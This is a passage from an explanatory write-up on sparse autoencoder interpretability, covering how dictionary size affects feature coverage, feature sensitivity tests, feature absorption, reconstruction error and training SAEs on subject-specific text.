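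A bigger dictionary does not always make a concept such as Hebrew easier to find. If the dictionary is too small, Hebrew may share a feature with other scripts. If it is very large, it may have separate features for Hebrew prayers, names and web pages, but none that covers the whole script.

### A tally of safety-related features

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben checked whether features from one dictionary also appear in a much larger one. Anthropic had published lists of features that might matter for safety. Huben took 22 from the 1-million-feature dictionary and looked for similar ones in the list for the 34-million-feature dictionary. He found counterparts for seven, including a feature for biological weapons. He found none for the other 15, which included features for phishing attacks, political revolution and secretly spying on someone. He concluded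 that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, and worried that even a very important feature might be found only with a lucky random seed.

A commenter replied that the published lists were not exhaustive. He was 80% confident that someone with access to Anthropic's feature browser could find counterparts for at least some of the missing 15. Huben accepted that the lists might be incomplete but wondered how Anthropic had compiled them, since some features formed neat pairs across the two dictionaries.

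The objection is strong, because seven of 22 is the overlap between two selections of features, and the lists don't show how many of the 22 concepts the full dictionary covers. Feature splitting also makes counterparts harder to recognise, because a broad feature in the small dictionary may correspond to several narrow ones in the large one. The boroughs test is better evidence that dictionaries are incomplete, because it checks a fixed list of concepts against the dictionary itself.

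### Features that miss examples of their own concept

A dictionary can have a feature for a concept and still miss many instances of it, and the feature's top examples won't show these misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for such gaps. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini was given the passages but no description of the feature, so a poor description could not lower the score.

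The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 2,061 remained. Most had high sensitivity, but even among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how easy they are to interpret, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (under 2%) on at most a fifth.

To check that the new passages were fair tests, people rated 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The low scores therefore seem to come from the features and not from badly written passages.

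Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The researchers found the same decline in all seven kinds of SAE they tested with smaller dictionaries. ReLU SAEs, the kind used for A/1, had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and were among the lowest on a Pythia model, even though their features reappear more reliably when training is repeated with a different seed.

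These averages leave out the features that matter most for rare concepts. The test required 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which excluded features active on fewer than about one token in 133,000. It also excluded features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the filters removed 79% of features from the million-feature dictionaries. Among the remaining features, rarer ones were no less sensitive than common ones, but that may not hold for the excluded features.

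### How a narrow feature absorbs a general one

One cause of low sensitivity is well understood. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that respond to the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption*. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A different feature, 1085, responds to "short" and its variants.

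Chanin and colleagues found that feature 1085 also supplies the information that "short" starts with S. They trained a linear probe to detect words starting with S. Feature 1085 aligns with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but on "short" it is about five times as active as 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but removing only the part of 1085 outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the general one.

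An SAE would learn this because of the sparsity penalty. As in the earlier example with two neurons, the penalty is smaller for one feature that points halfway between two directions than for two features used together. An SAE can therefore represent "short" with a single feature that combines the word with its initial S, and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction is equally exact, and the general feature remains available for every other word that starts with S.

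Absorption requires one concept to imply the other, as "short" implies an initial S. The researchers confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. After the researchers changed the data so that the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's version of the first switched off whenever the second was present.

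Ordinary feature splitting causes fewer problems than absorption. In another dictionary, one feature responds to words that start with a lowercase l and a second to words that start with a capital L. Someone who finds both can easily see which words each one covers. Absorption leaves gaps in a feature's coverage that look arbitrary, and a different narrow feature may cover each gap. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

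Later benchmarks have made absorption easier to measure. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the test to every layer of a model and also counts cases in which a general feature is only weakened or several narrow features share its role. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the newer test measures each feature's contribution to the probe directly, without removing features from the model. Matryoshka SAEs, a recent design, train nested dictionaries of several sizes together and are meant to reduce such problems with large dictionaries. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, however, Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as the dictionaries grew.

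Absorption could also explain why the main Arabic feature of A/1 does not fire on the prefix "al-", since the prefix implies Arabic script, but different features could equally just cover different parts of Arabic. Either way, a detector that used only the main feature would miss one of the most common elements of Arabic text.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error contains whatever the dictionary's features do not capture. Dictionary A/1 preserves 79% of the reduction in loss that network A's MLP layer provides, and the largest dictionary, A/5, with 131,072 features, preserves 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues present A/5 as an extreme example of what more features or a weaker sparsity penalty can achieve, so its size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

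The effect of dictionary size is easier to isolate in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, because all eight used the same penalty. The smallest, with 768 features, preserved 91.5% of the loss reduction, and the largest, with 98,304, preserved 98.0%. A 128-fold increase in size therefore removed about three quarters of the shortfall. These percentages are not comparable with those for network A, because setting the whole residual stream to zero does far more harm than setting one MLP layer to zero.

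Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last. Rare concepts also barely affect an average over ordinary text. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100,000, and lacking a feature for it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, a very large error. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. A dictionary could therefore lack features for thousands of such concepts and still preserve almost all of a layer's contribution.

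### Training on selected text

If frequency determines which concepts get features, training a dictionary on text from a single subject area could help it find that area's rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens overall may occur once in 10,000 within its subject area. By the rule from Sonnet, a dictionary trained on that area would need about 10,000 live features, instead of 10 million, to have an even chance of including the concept.

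Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with what they call specialized SAEs. They started with an ordinary SAE of 16,384 features for a Gemma model and about 9,000 tokens of physics papers. They used a search program that compares passages by meaning to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection, then continued training the SAE on this text. At the same sparsity, the specialized SAE reconstructed the model's activations on physics papers better than one trained further on the whole collection. Searching by meaning also worked better than matching keywords, especially on physics text in a different format from the papers.

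The paper tested whether the specialized SAE had gained features for rare concepts by looking at the ten tokens that each feature makes most likely. It grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared on at least one feature's list. The specialized SAE covered a significantly higher proportion of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This test measures which tokens the features promote, but doesn't establish that each feature responds reliably to its concept.

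One practical test used a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by relying on gender. The researchers used five example biographies to find 8 million tokens of similar text, specialized SAEs on that text, and removed gender-related features from the classifier. This raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group where the classifier did worst. Because gender is not a rare concept, the result is better evidence that SAEs learn useful features from selected text than that they learn rare ones.

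Muhamed and colleagues also changed how training weighs its errors. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which rare examples contribute little. Their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, uses

tilted loss = (1/t) log( (1/N) Σ e^(t·L_i) )

L_i is the SAE's loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and a larger t gives more weight to examples with higher losses. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each example 1% of the influence on training, while t = 2 gives the rare one about 97%. The researchers report that tilted training covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over individual ones. Because the formula depends only on the size of the error, it can also give more weight to examples that are hard to reconstruct for reasons other than rarity.

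One of Huben's co-authors describes a more extreme case in the comments on his post. He and his colleagues trained an SAE only on chess data, using a model with extra chess training, and all the features they found were about chess. The same discussion includes a proposal to train SAEs on English and Arabic text in various proportions until an Arabic feature appears. Running this experiment on network A would show how much Arabic text an SAE needs and whether the frequency rule extends to scripts. Sonnet and its SAEs were trained on very similar text, so the Sonnet results don't show whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the SAE's training text or because the model itself represents it poorly. The experiment would distinguish these explanations, because adding Arabic to the SAE's training text could help only in the first case.

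Selecting text gives up part of the advantage SAEs have over probes, because someone has to suspect that physics or Arabic matters before collecting the relevant text. They do not need to know in advance which features they will find.
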